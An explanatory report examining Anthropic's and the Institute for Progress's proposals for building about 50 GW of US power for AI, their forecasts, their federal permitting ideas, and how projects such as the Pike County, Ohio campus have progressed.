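# The Anthropic and Institute for Progress case for building far more AI power in the United States

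## What Anthropic and the Institute for Progress asked for, and how they reached their figures

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic and the Institute for Progress (IFP) argued that the United States had to build electric power and data centers for artificial intelligence (AI) far faster, or companies would train the most capable systems abroad. Anthropic is the American company that makes the Claude models, and IFP is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. Anthropic wanted about 50 gigawatts (GW) of power for the American AI industry as a whole. IFP wanted areas of the country where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 GW each.

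IFP published first, with a three-part series, *Compute in America* (2024). Brian Potter wrote the opening part, *How to Build an AI Data Center* (June 2024), which explained how data centers work and why their builders had become short of electricity. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta, who direct IFP's work on emerging technology and on infrastructure, wrote the other two parts, a set of forecasts in October 2024 and a policy program in February 2025. On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked the public what an AI Action Plan should contain. Anthropic gave a fuller version of its position in *Build AI in America*, dated 21 July 2025.

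### Terms and scale

Gigawatts measure capacity, the most power a plant can supply or a data center can draw at one moment. A country's energy use over a year is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). When Potter wrote in 2024, a large data center needed about 100 megawatts, or a tenth of a gigawatt, roughly the demand of 75,000 homes. Fifty gigawatts would supply 500 data centers of that size. Running at full capacity for all 8,760 hours of a year, they would use 438 TWh, about a tenth of the somewhat more than 4,000 TWh that American power plants generate annually.

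Actual consumption would be lower, because data centers do not draw their full capacity all the time. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, has forecast up to 132 GW of American data center capacity in 2028. Running constantly at full capacity, those data centers would use over a quarter of national generation, but The Decoder reported that the lab forecasts actual use of around 12 percent. The lab must therefore expect data centers to average about half their capacity. IFP assumed average use of 80 percent for AI chips.

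Training makes an AI model, and inference runs the finished model for users. Both use accelerators, which are chips specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs). A cluster is a set of linked computers that work on one task, on one campus or several. Inference can run on a few dozen chips and works better near customers, because distance adds delay. A frontier training run uses tens of thousands of chips or more and can take place wherever power is available. Training is therefore easier to move abroad, and both organizations cared most about keeping it in the United States.

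Owners want to run these chips day and night. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per GPU, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the electricity at about 5 percent of that, so an owner will pay much more for power rather than leave the chips idle. Owners therefore want firm power, meaning electricity available around the clock in any weather. Solar panels with enough batteries can provide this, and Anthropic thought they might be among the cheapest choices in the near term.

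Both Anthropic and IFP attributed much of the delay in building to approvals. Interconnection is the study, approval and upgrade work required before a power plant or a large user can connect to the grid. Developers can avoid some of it with behind-the-meter generation, which means power plants at the data center that supply it directly. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to review environmental effects before they approve or fund a project. A categorical exclusion exempts a type of project from detailed NEPA review. Anthropic wanted the executive branch to speed up these steps under existing law. IFP proposed special compute zones, where the government would speed up and help finance the building of clusters of at least 5 GW in return for strong security. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president prioritize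 defense-related orders and finance production for defense.

### Why build in the United States

IFP first made the economic argument that whoever builds the largest clusters will capture much of the value of frontier AI. American firms had developed about 70 percent of the models since 2020 that set a record for computation when they came out. IFP added that if training happens elsewhere, Washington will have less say over how companies develop powerful models and who gets hold of dangerous capabilities. It also considered theft, since running a stolen model costs far less than training one. IFP judged that spies would fail more often against a site on American soil, where the intelligence agencies have the resources and legal power to respond.

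Anthropic made much the same case to OSTP in starker terms. It warned that without enough power at home, American developers might have to move operations overseas or postpone research. It said authoritarian governments were already using cheap energy to attract them, and that a company that stored its models in such a country would risk theft, disruption or coercion.

The evidence that companies were leaving was weaker. IFP cited a campus of about 5 GW that the data center firm Scala had proposed in Brazil, Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42, and a $30 billion infrastructure fund that the asset manager BlackRock was launching with an Emirati sovereign wealth fund. These were a proposal and two investments, not frontier training runs that had moved abroad. IFP also gave firms two reasons to stay, which were that the best engineers for this work are in America and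 that tighter American export controls could cut a foreign site off from advanced chips. The security argument is stronger because it does not depend on how many firms would leave. But IFP wrote that American data centers were poorly equipped to resist state-backed hackers, so a domestic site protects a model only if its owner spends much more on security. Building in the United States gives Washington jurisdiction over the data centers but does not by itself create rules for overseeing them.

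Anthropic is also a very large buyer of power and would benefit directly from faster construction. That is a reason to check its forecasts, though it does not make them wrong. In November 2025 Anthropic announced $50 billion of data centers in Texas, New York and elsewhere. A year later, *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) reported that Anthropic was paying $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, and that its commitments for computing and infrastructure had reached about $900.9 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors lists a failure to secure enough computing as a significant risk to the business. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) gives Anthropic's capacity as 1.4 GW in 2025 and more than 15 GW in 2028.

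### Anthropic's 50 gigawatts

Anthropic's request changed between March and July 2025. In March, Anthropic proposed a national target of 50 *additional* gigawatts (GW) for AI by 2027, and projected that training a single frontier model would take about 5 GW that year. In July, it wrote that the American AI sector was on track to need at least 50 GW *in total* by 2028. This figure was a forecast rather than a target, and it included existing capacity. Anthropic also lowered its estimate for a single training run in 2027 to 2 GW, and projected 5 GW for 2028 instead. In February 2026, when it promised to cover the electricity price increases that its data centers cause, Anthropic no longer gave a year, and wrote of at least 50 GW "over the next several years".

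Anthropic's July report reaches its figure in two ways, the first of which draws on other organizations' forecasts. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows chips and data centers, had forecast in early 2024 that AI computing equipment would need about 80 GW worldwide by 2028, including 56 GW in the United States, before counting cooling and other overheads. The RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, projected 117 GW worldwide by the same year by extrapolating chip production. Berkeley Lab expected American data centers of every kind to need 74 to 132 GW, most of it for AI. The United States accounts for almost half of the power that data centers use worldwide, and Anthropic concluded that the country must be ready to run at least 50 GW to keep pace.

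These forecasts measure different things, so they need adjusting before they can be compared. With 30 percent added for overheads, the factor IFP uses, the SemiAnalysis forecast for the United States comes to about 73 GW. Half of RAND's figure is about 58 GW, so 50 GW is a cautious estimate by either forecast. It is less clear how much to trust the forecasts themselves. Anthropic recalled that a leading one from 2023 had put AI's worldwide need in 2028 at only 14 to 19 GW. The last step also assumes that the United States must keep its present share, half of the world's AI power, to keep its technical lead. Nobody has shown that a country with a somewhat smaller share would lose that lead.

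The second method starts from a single training run. Anthropic reasoned that if "a handful" of American companies each need 5 GW, frontier training alone requires 20 to 25 GW, which implies four or five companies. Inference takes roughly as much power or more. An equal split gives a total of 40 to 50 GW, so reaching "at least 50" requires either five companies or a larger share for inference. Google reported that inference made up about 60 percent of its AI computing in 2019 to 2021, and at that ratio the total would be 50 to 62.5 GW. The estimate also assumes that all of these companies build at full size in the same year.

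The argument depends mostly on the 5 GW figure, for which Anthropic cited a law firm's article on what leading AI companies expected, IFP's October 2024 report, and its own projections. It also cited IFP for the claim about inference. The two organizations' agreement on the number therefore doesn't come from two separate studies. Anthropic's own projections might count as independent evidence, but its projection for 2027 had just changed by 60 percent.

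### The Institute for Progress's 5 gigawatts

IFP started from the growth in computation used for the largest training runs, which had increased about fivefold a year for some 15 years. Part of this growth comes from better chips, since the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, and most of the rest comes from rising hardware budgets. IFP expected the trend to last to 2030, though it saw a possible shortage of training data. The runs of 2030 would need around 400 trillion words, slightly more than the forecast stock of public text. IFP expected images, video and model-generated text to fill the gap.

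A developer can get more computation without a bigger cluster by training for longer or keeping the chips busier. OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, on a cluster only 6 times as fast. Its training run lasted 95 days, compared with 15 for GPT-3, and the chips worked at 33 percent of their peak rate, up from 20 percent.

IFP argues that little of this reserve remains. Using the chips perfectly, which is close to impossible, would yield 2.5 times as much computation. Runs could stretch to about 14 months, 4.4 times as long as GPT-4's, but beyond that point a developer would do better to start later with improved hardware and software. Together, the two changes would increase computation 11-fold. At fivefold growth a year, demand rises 11-fold in ln 11 / ln 5 ≈ 1.5 years, so even the best case would cover about 18 months of growth.

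That is a good argument that clusters must grow if the trend continues, but it does not produce the 5 GW figure. IFP based that figure on what companies were planning, chiefly a March 2024 press report that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a supercomputer of up to 5 GW for as early as 2028. IFP then noted that its own extrapolation pointed to a similar scale, with more than a million accelerators for the models of 2030.

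The match is loose. Elsewhere, IFP assumes about 1 kilowatt per GPU plus 30 percent for overheads, so a million GPUs would draw about 1.3 GW. Reaching 5 GW would take nearly four million of them, or chips that each draw several times as much power. Future chips may well draw that much, but then the result depends on a guess about hardware that did not yet exist.

The two organizations also meant slightly different things by 5 GW. IFP expected a 5 GW cluster to spread over several campuses, since utilities have trouble delivering gigawatts to one place, and noted that Google had already trained its Gemini Ultra model across more than one data center. Anthropic wrote of single data centers of 5 GW. If training can be spread across sites, finding 5 GW in one place matters less, but the engineering is harder because distant chips take longer to exchange data and one slow part holds up the rest.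 The two organizations also gave different dates. IFP said 2030, while Anthropic said 2027 and then 2028. *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, an outside article by Bye, also gave 2030.

### The 130-gigawatt forecast

IFP also forecast that the power demand of AI data centers worldwide, around 10 GW in 2024, would grow by 130 GW by 2030. It started from an estimate that manufacturers made 4.8 million AI chips in 2023, including 3.85 million GPUs and just under a million of Google's TPUs. It assumed that production would grow 50 percent a year, following a forecast by the chip manufacturer TSMC, and that a quarter of the chips would be retired each year. Each GPU draws 1,020 watts on average, including its share of the server's power, and each TPU draws 277 watts. IFP multiplied the total by 1.3 to cover cooling and other overheads. It compared the resulting forecast with four other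 estimates.

| Estimate | Growth in worldwide AI power demand | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production | 130 GW | 2024–2030 |
| Chip production, with overheads falling from 30 to 5 percent | 105 GW | 2024–2030 |
| SemiAnalysis data, with 30 percent overheads | 90 GW | 2024–2028 |
| SemiAnalysis data, with falling overheads | 78 GW | 2024–2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | about 20 GW | 2024–2030 |

The forecasts cover different periods, so they are hard to compare directly. IFP's method gives growth of only about 52 GW by 2028, well under SemiAnalysis's 90 GW. IFP's 130 GW is the largest figure mainly because it covers two more years. The outlier is the forecast from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, which assumed that servers would become steadily more efficient. IFP attributed most of the gap to different assumptions about how many of the new chips would use a lot of power.

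IFP made an error in its chip count. It wrote that production would reach around 40 million accelerators a year by 2030, but 4.8 million growing by half every year comes to 36 million in 2028, 55 million in 2029 and 82 million in 2030. Worked through year by year, the forecast's inputs give 130 GW with the 82 million chips. If production in 2030 were 40 million, the same method would give about 67 GW, roughly half the forecast.

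IFP compared this demand with a forecast that American power generation would grow by only 30 GW by 2030. Much of that growth would come from solar and wind, and some was already needed for electric vehicles and industry. IFP concluded that most new AI data centers would have to be built abroad. However, this compares global demand with American supply. If the United States hosted half of the new data centers, they would need 65 GW, still more than twice the forecast growth. But under the Goldman Sachs estimate, the American half would need 10 GW, and IFP's conclusion fails.

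The 30 GW figure is weaker still, because it comes from the 2021 outlook of the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal statistics agency for energy, which predates the AI boom. The EIA projects generation to match the demand it expects, so the figure estimates how much new power the country would have wanted without the boom. It is little evidence of how much the country could build once customers wanted it.

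### The comparison with China

Both organizations cited China as a rival that was building much faster. Anthropic wrote that China brought more than 400 GW of new generating capacity online in 2024 and the United States roughly a tenth as much. IFP wrote that China had added an average of 50 GW a year since 2010, against a forecast of about 5 GW a year for the United States. Both ratios are ten to one, but the units seem to differ. The 5 GW figure cannot be capacity if the United States added some 40 GW of capacity in 2024 alone. It makes sense as average output, because adding 5 GW a year for six years gives 30 GW, which around the clock produces 263 TWh a year, equivalent to annual growth of about 1 percent.

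Anthropic's comparison is more dramatic than IFP's but less relevant to AI. The 400 GW figure comes from a briefing on China's record additions of solar and wind power. A solar farm typically averages 15 to 25 percent of its capacity over a year, so 400 GW of solar would supply 60 to 100 GW on average, and none at night without storage. Much of the capacity the United States added has the same limitation, so the ratio between the two countries may be about right even though the absolute figure is misleading. IFP had a better example for firm power. China built 25 GW of nuclear capacity between 2014 and 2019, while Plant Vogtle in Georgia, the first newly built American nuclear plant in decades, took more than 14 years.

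Some of the gap reflects demand. Anthropic noted that American electricity use had grown by less than 1 percent a year for two decades, which gave utilities little reason to build new plants. Anthropic put more weight on permits. It said that a construction permit typically takes three to six months in China, while American environmental and zoning reviews take years. The Chinese figure comes from a law firm's checklist, which adds that complex projects in major cities may take longer, so Anthropic was comparing ordinary Chinese projects with large American ones. It attributed China's speed partly to laxer standards and partly to a political system in which the central government orders deadlines and local officials depend on construction for revenue, but it did not recommend copying this approach.

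China's lead in power plants does not mean it also leads in AI data centers. An article that Anthropic cited put spending on China's program of western data center hubs at $6.1 billion over two years. IFP reported that Microsoft alone was on track to invest $80 billion in AI data centers in 2025. The state-owned Bank of China had since committed $140 billion to AI infrastructure, which is closer to the American scale, but this was a commitment rather than completed construction.

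## Anthropic's plan for faster federal approval

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic explained how the executive branch could use existing law to get 5 GW training sites running by 2028. Each site requires a data center, power plants to supply it and transmission lines to connect them. Anthropic counted six main types of permit that could apply to each of these three projects, because federal, state and local governments have their own rules on land use and the environment. State utility commissions must also approve new lines, and utilities must connect the power plants to the grid.

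### The obstacles and the 2026 deadline

| Obstacle | Usual length | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|---|
| State and local zoning | Several years | Build on federal land |
| NEPA review | Often years | Advance review, exclusions, reuse of earlier reviews |
| New transmission lines | Over 10 years on average | Federal approval in place of state approval |
| Interconnection of power plants | 4–6 years | Utility reforms to reach 2–3 years, with federal orders as a last resort |

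Anthropic called zoning especially onerous, citing a survey of wind and solar developers that listed it among the most common reasons for failed projects. Transmission was another obstacle, as the country built only 55 miles of high-voltage line in 2023, compared with an average of 1,700 miles a year from 2010 to 2014. Behind-the-meter generation could in principle avoid the grid, but Anthropic doubted that anyone could build 5 GW of it at one site by 2028, since the largest American nuclear plants reach only 4 to 4.5 GW.

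Developers generally need all of these approvals except interconnection before they can start building. Anthropic expected a frontier data center to take 18 to 24 months to build, so a site opening in 2028 needed its approvals in 2026. That left about a year for steps that often take several years each. Developers can pursue the approvals in parallel, but one late approval delays the whole site.

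### Federal land in place of local zoning

Anthropic's main idea was to build on federal land. It proposed that the Departments of Defense and Energy lease sites for data centers in the western states, and that the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages vast areas of public land there, lease nearby land for power plants. Developers who build on federal land avoid state and local zoning, but they need a NEPA review because the lease is a federal decision. The federal government runs NEPA reviews itself, so it has more power to speed them up than to hurry a county zoning board.

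Building on federal land helps only where zoning is a worse obstacle than NEPA review, since a private project that needs no federal permit or money avoids NEPA altogether. Anthropic presented federal land as an option alongside private sites. Even on federal land, state agencies still handle most Clean Air Act permits. Anthropic also conceded that the laws protecting wetlands and historic sites may lack national security exemptions that clearly cover AI, and it advised choosing sites where those laws would cause little trouble.

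The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, two days after the date on Anthropic's report. The same day, President Trump signed an executive order to speed up permits for data centers with more than 100 megawatts of new AI load. Both the plan and the order called for opening federal land to data centers. Anthropic welcomed the plan and said many of its recommendations reflected the company's March submission. The July report came too late to have had much influence. On 24 July, the Department of Energy named four sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

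Progress since then has been uneven. The department asked for proposals at Oak Ridge in October 2025 but later turned them down to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge -- for now*. It chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at Paducah with its own gas and battery plant, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026). The contractor Amentum won the right to negotiate a lease at Savannah River for a data center with 2 GW of on-site generation, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).

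The Army has its own program. In March 2026 it entered exclusive talks with the investment firm Carlyle over Fort Bliss in Texas and with the data center company CyrusOne over Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. 李, in *以土地换算力* ("Land for Computing Power"), cites a Financial Times report that each project would cost about $2 billion. The companies would pay for everything, and the Army would receive computing capacity in return for the land. If the $2 billion includes chips, IFP's figure of $45,000 per GPU implies about 44,000 GPUs at each base, drawing roughly 60 megawatts, far less than 5 GW. In November the Army offered land at nine more bases on 25-year leases. Cook (2026), in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects*, reports that the Army will reject any proposal for a data center without a power plant.

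The largest project is at another Department of Energy site, the former Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. In March 2026 federal officials joined SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, at a groundbreaking ceremony for a 10 GW campus. OpenAI has since agreed to lease about 8 GW of it, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026).

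Much of the campus may not be on federal land. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026) records a lease of about 189 acres at the old plant. *Portsmouth Data Center*, SB Energy's notice to the federal Permitting Council, describes the complex as being on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. The company requested no permitting help from the Department of Energy. The private land contains streams and wetlands, so SB Energy needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and that permit requires a NEPA review. It also needs state environmental permits. Anthropic's exchange was meant to spare a developer one of the two sets of approvals, but SB Energy needs both on this land.

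The federal permit then fell behind schedule. In September 2026 the Permitting Council attributed the delay to a large change in the project area, which SB Energy had made to avoid a cultural site. *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026) reports that the company has cut the area in its application from more than 1,000 acres to less than 500. SB Energy said it had several reasons for dropping the land and still plans 10 GW in the county. Anthropic had wanted the government to choose sites carefully to avoid problems such as wetlands and cultural sites.

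Geography also weakened the exchange. Anthropic preferred the West because Bureau of Land Management (BLM) land there could also supply the power. Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina have almost no BLM land, so developers there have turned mainly to gas. In Ohio, those gas plants need a state siting board's approval.

### Shorter environmental reviews

The NEPA tools Anthropic proposed would all reduce the work an agency must do after picking a site. The first was a "programmatic" review, which would study the general effects of AI data centers before anyone chose a location. Agencies could then rely on that review and examine only the local effects at each site. Anthropic wanted the review to run from July 2025 to June 2026.

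Categorical exclusions go further by removing the detailed review altogether. Under a 2023 law, one agency can adopt another's exclusions. Anthropic pointed to an Air Force exclusion for projects similar to earlier ones shown to have insignificant effects in a similar setting. The Bureau of Land Management could adopt it to approve geothermal plants that resemble those it has already reviewed.

Agencies can also reuse earlier findings, such as the Navy's 2024 assessment of a data center at Naval Air Station Lemoore in California and BLM's study of solar development, completed the same year, which covers more than 30 million acres. For geothermal power, Anthropic wanted BLM to combine the review for leasing the land with the review for building the plant. It also asked for broader national security exemptions in agencies' own rules and for Congress to pass a narrow NEPA exemption for AI data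 centers on federal sites.

These tools suit some parts of a project better than others. Exclusions are for actions that normally have no significant effect, which plausibly describes a fiber-optic cable or a small geothermal plant, but not a 5 GW campus with gas turbines. The Department of Energy used an exclusion at Portsmouth in April 2026, but for an environmental assessment of the leased land, not for the campus itself. Programmatic reviews are also limited, because a general study of data centers cannot reveal a cultural site in Pike County.

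Anthropic got many of the rule changes it wanted. In May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more discretion over the scope of NEPA reviews, and many agencies issued shorter procedures that summer. The Action Plan also recommended new exclusions for data centers and wider use of FAST-41, a program created in 2015 under which the Permitting Council coordinates agencies and publishes a timetable for each project. The Ohio campus joined in June 2026 as the program's first project in high-performance computing, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). FAST-41 makes delays visible and puts pressure on agencies, but it leaves the permit requirements in place.

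Congress has worked on broader changes, including the SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025. It would narrow NEPA reviews and give opponents less time to sue. Another measure, BAAJA, is a permitting law that weakens NEPA, according to the energy news site Heatmap. The fight over BAAJA partly divided newer climate groups such as Evergreen Action from older environmental organizations such as Earthjustice. The split makes sense because a long review can delay a solar farm or a power line as easily as a gas plant.

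### Power lines without state approval

Few sites have enough transmission capacity to take several extra gigawatts, so Anthropic looked for ways to build lines quickly. One was to run lines entirely across federal land, where they need no state or local approval. The other was to use Section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which lets the Department of Energy become a partner in a private transmission project. The department interprets the law as preserving its sovereign immunity, so state regulators have no jurisdiction over the project. Section 1222 applies only in the parts of the West and the south-central states where one of two federal power agencies operates. Anthropic said that a 2021 infrastructure law gave the department similar powers.

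The main test of Section 1222 was the Plains and Eastern line, which was to carry wind power about 700 miles from Oklahoma through Arkansas to Tennessee. The department asked for proposals in 2010. In 2011, Arkansas regulators refused to recognize the line's developer, Clean Line Energy, as a utility. The department agreed in March 2016 to take part in the project. Arkansas's members of Congress objected, and landowners sued. A federal judge ruled for the department in December 2017, but the Tennessee Valley Authority, Clean Line's main intended customer, never agreed to buy the power. Clean Line sold the Oklahoma part of the project and ended its partnership with the department in March 2018, and the line was never built as planned.

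The case supports Anthropic's legal theory, at least in a trial court, but it is a poor precedent for speed. The department took almost six years to go from its request for proposals to an agreement, while Anthropic allowed about one year for the proposals, the NEPA review and the approval together. However, Anthropic proposed much easier projects. Its lines would run for several dozen miles within one state, and each would have an AI company waiting for the power, so they would avoid the lack of a buyer that ended Plains and Eastern.

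Section 1222 does not cover Ohio. The utility AEP has been seeking approval there for a high-voltage line for the Pike County campus through the state's own process, and filed a settlement on 3 November 2026, according to *Route 23, Ohio* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

### Ordering a grid connection

Anthropic first wanted utilities to improve their own interconnection procedures. Utilities could study applications in batches, use better software, auction places in the queue, or connect a data center sooner if it agreed to use less power on days of peak demand. The aim was to cut the wait for new power plants from 4–6 years to 2–3. Even the shorter wait is tight, because a developer who applied in July 2025 would connect between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

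If reform failed, the government could order a connection. The president's priority power under Title I of the DPA extends to services, and Anthropic argued that a grid connection is one. It proposed using this power only for frontier training sites that had no other way to connect. The alternative was Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary of energy order temporary connections in an emergency, including one caused by a sudden rise in demand. The secretary would have to renew the order every 90 days. Anthropic admitted that both options could be difficult to use, operationally and politically.

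The practical limits are at least as serious. An order can move a project to the front of the queue, but it doesn't supply transformers, and Anthropic itself put the wait for critical grid equipment from American producers at about three years. Lenders may also hesitate to finance a campus whose connection depends on an emergency order that must be renewed every 90 days. The Department of Energy has used Section 202(c) repeatedly since May 2025, but it has done so to keep old power plants open, including the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan.

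In October 2025 the secretary of energy, Chris Wright, directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to consider national rules for connecting large users such as data centers. FERC stopped short of what the administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). In June 2026 it instead found that the major grid operators' own rules appeared inadequate for data centers. Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators did not find them, according to *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

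PJM, which runs the grid in Ohio and much of the mid-Atlantic, wanted to be able to cut off large users that did not bring matching new generation. FERC said in October that this intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). In November, PJM proposed studying large users and power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*), which resembles the batching that Anthropic suggested. If FERC approves the proposal and PJM completes the review within a year, the study stage will be much shorter, though the grid upgrades that follow will still take time.

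### Measures for inference

Because inference needs many smaller data centers, Anthropic proposed helping the power industry as a whole. The government would build reserves of transformers, circuit breakers and turbines by promising to buy them whenever prices fell below a set level. Loan guarantees would encourage manufacturers to expand even if they feared AI demand might fade. Anthropic also wanted more lending for transmission lines and nuclear power, and more support for apprenticeships, particularly for electricians.

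### The timetable

Anthropic called its dates targets rather than forecasts. It assumed that the government would successfully adopt the proposals, that sites would be well chosen, and that neither money nor supplies would cause serious delays.

| Project | Main federal approvals | Construction complete |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Solar farms with storage | June 2026 | January 2028 |
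| Transmission lines | June 2026 | Early 2028 |
| Gas plants | Late 2026 | Late 2028 |
| Geothermal plants | In stages, to late 2027 | Late 2028 |

On this schedule, a data center that opened in early 2028 would depend on solar power, batteries and the existing grid for most of its first year. If solar panels average 25 percent of their capacity, a constant supply of 5 GW takes 20 GW of panels. The target date for gas power is optimistic even by Anthropic's own estimate that a large gas plant takes 2 to 3 years to build, which means that permits in late 2026 would lead to completion between late 2028 and late 2029. The target also doesn't account for the wait for turbines.

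SB Energy is well behind this schedule in Ohio. It applied for its wetlands permit in May 2026, a month before Anthropic's target for finishing the environmental reviews. In November the company was starting to grade a limited area where it already had the necessary permits, and satellite images showed cleared land but no foundations. It expects the first 800 megawatts to come online in phases from 2028, and construction of the rest to continue through 2032. Cape Fear Advisors found in SB Energy's filings that the gas plants, about 9.2 GW in all, are neither financed nor built. The state siting board had scheduled hearings on a 1.77 GW plant for December 2026 and January 2027, while a 5 GW plant had not reached the formal application stage.

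Of Anthropic's proposals, offering federal sites has come closest to producing construction. In Ohio, the site's spare grid capacity mattered more than avoiding zoning. The existing grid will provide most of the power for the first 800 megawatts. According to SB Energy's filing, the nearby lines have room partly because the enrichment plant, which used a huge amount of electricity, has closed. An old industrial site with spare grid capacity would be valuable even if the federal government didn't own the land.

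### Objections from states, residents and environmental groups

Zoning hearings give neighbors a direct say over a project, and building on federal land removes much of that say. *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), from the Society of Environmental Journalists, relays a report that officials were acting partly to "overcome growing local opposition". Anthropic's answer was to choose places where a data center would affect few people. Such places may be hard to agree on. Cook cites an August 2026 poll in which about three in five American adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply from four months earlier.

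The two counties around Oak Ridge have introduced two-year moratoriums, though these do not bind the city. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an environmental group, wants an 18-month national pause so that governments can set rules on pollution, cost and transparency first. That pause would delay a site past Anthropic's 2028 date. But the group argues that rules are easier to set before construction, and faster permits would not address that concern.

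Pike County residents spent more than three hours on 24 November telling county commissioners about their fears for their land, health and homes (Salley, 2026, *Do our lives not matter?*). Those fears have a specific basis in the contaminated groundwater that the enrichment plant left. Ohio's environmental agency warned that pumping nearby could draw it off the site (Salley, 2026, *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*). OpenAI has said that the cooling system will recirculate its water, so continuing use will be similar to an office building's. This is a good reply to the usual complaint about water consumption, but the danger from pumping still depends on where the water comes from and how the builders handle groundwater during construction.

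States object to losing control over what gets built and who pays. Anthropic argued that federal approval of power lines would let the federal government charge their cost to developers and protect other customers. SB Energy has promised to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission, according to the Department of Energy, and to make spare power available to the grid. Apart from transmission costs, a very large new customer can raise the price of electricity itself if supply does not keep up, and the company is relying on the gas plants to prevent that. The first data centers are due to start drawing on the existing grid in 2028, whether or not those plants are ready.

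## The Institute for Progress plan for special compute zones

The Institute for Progress's February 2025 plan for special compute zones ties federal help with power to strong security. Its energy proposals start from the cost of leaving AI chips idle.

### Why IFP wanted power plants at the data center

IFP calculated that a year's electricity for one H100, then Nvidia's previous-generation data center GPU, costs about $552. The chip draws up to 700 watts. IFP assumed average use of 80 percent, overheads of 25 percent and a price of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour:

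700 W × 0.8 × 1.25 × 8,760 hours × $0.09 per 1,000 watt-hours ≈ $552

The hardware costs about $11,250 a year. IFP's electricity figure is probably too low, because it leaves out the rest of the server. At the 1,020 watts per GPU and 30 percent overheads that IFP used in its forecast of worldwide demand, electricity comes to about $1,045 a year, or 9 percent of the hardware cost instead of 5. The conclusion holds either way. A month of idleness wastes about $940 of hardware, more than IFP's estimate for a year's electricity.

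The Institute for Progress (IFP) cared more about getting firm power soon than about its price. Because transmission lines are slow to build, it preferred plants behind the meter, which supply a data center directly from the same site. More than 70 percent of the power projects that apply to join the grid withdraw, which IFP attributed to long waits and the cost of transmission upgrades. On-site plants also face legal problems, since some states make a company register as a utility before it can supply itself on the scale an AI data center needs.

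Anthropic and Ben Della Rocca, who led the Biden White House's work on AI infrastructure, both doubted that anyone could build 5 GW at one site by 2028. In ChinaTalk's *Energy*, a 2025 interview with Della Rocca, Fist and Datta, Della Rocca called it unrealistic to expect sites with even 3 to 5 GW of their own power in the short term. He added that a grid connection lets the owner sell surplus electricity and buy less backup equipment. IFP's position is easier to defend if a cluster is spread over several campuses, as IFP expected, because each campus then needs less power.

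### IFP's verdict on each source

IFP wanted an "all of the above" energy policy because every source of firm power had a serious drawback.

| Source | Scale and speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring coal plants | 35 GW at 74 plants due to close by the end of 2029 | Heavy pollution, and too little for the whole build-out |
| Gas | About three years to build | Scarce turbines, and a risk of becoming obsolete |
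| Enhanced geothermal | 1,500 wells for 5 GW | No plant of utility scale yet |
| Large reactors | Around 2030 at best | High costs and long delays |
| Small modular reactors | 5 to 300 megawatts each | None operating in the United States |
| Hydropower | 12 to 17 years for licensing and construction | Planned plants all under 100 megawatts |

IFP expected gas to provide most of the power in the near term. It reported that GE Vernova, the largest turbine manufacturer, had sold out beyond 2030, though IFP's evidence was mainly a social media post and interviews with two industry experts. IFP also saw a financial risk. A gas plant can take close to 20 years to pay for itself, while AI chips last about four, so the chips' owner will have several chances to switch to cheaper power before the plant has paid for itself. Fist told ChinaTalk that gas would probably be obsolete within about ten years.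 The risk is smaller for a plant connected to the grid, since it can sell power to other customers.

Enhanced geothermal uses drilling methods from the shale industry. Drillers fracture hot rock, pump cold water down one well and bring it up hot through two others to generate electricity. Each group of three wells produces about 10 MW, so 5 GW takes 500 groups. IFP calculated that the wells drilled in five major shale regions over five years would have been enough for more than 130 GW. It also cited an estimate that 61 percent of oil and gas workers could use their skills in geothermal work with little retraining.

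That is good evidence that the country has enough rigs and crews, but much weaker evidence that the wells will work as expected. IFP cited a pilot plant built by the company Fervo that produced 3.5 megawatts, and 5 GW is about 1,400 times as much. Della Rocca thought enhanced geothermal was most realistic after 2028 and conventional geothermal would contribute sooner.

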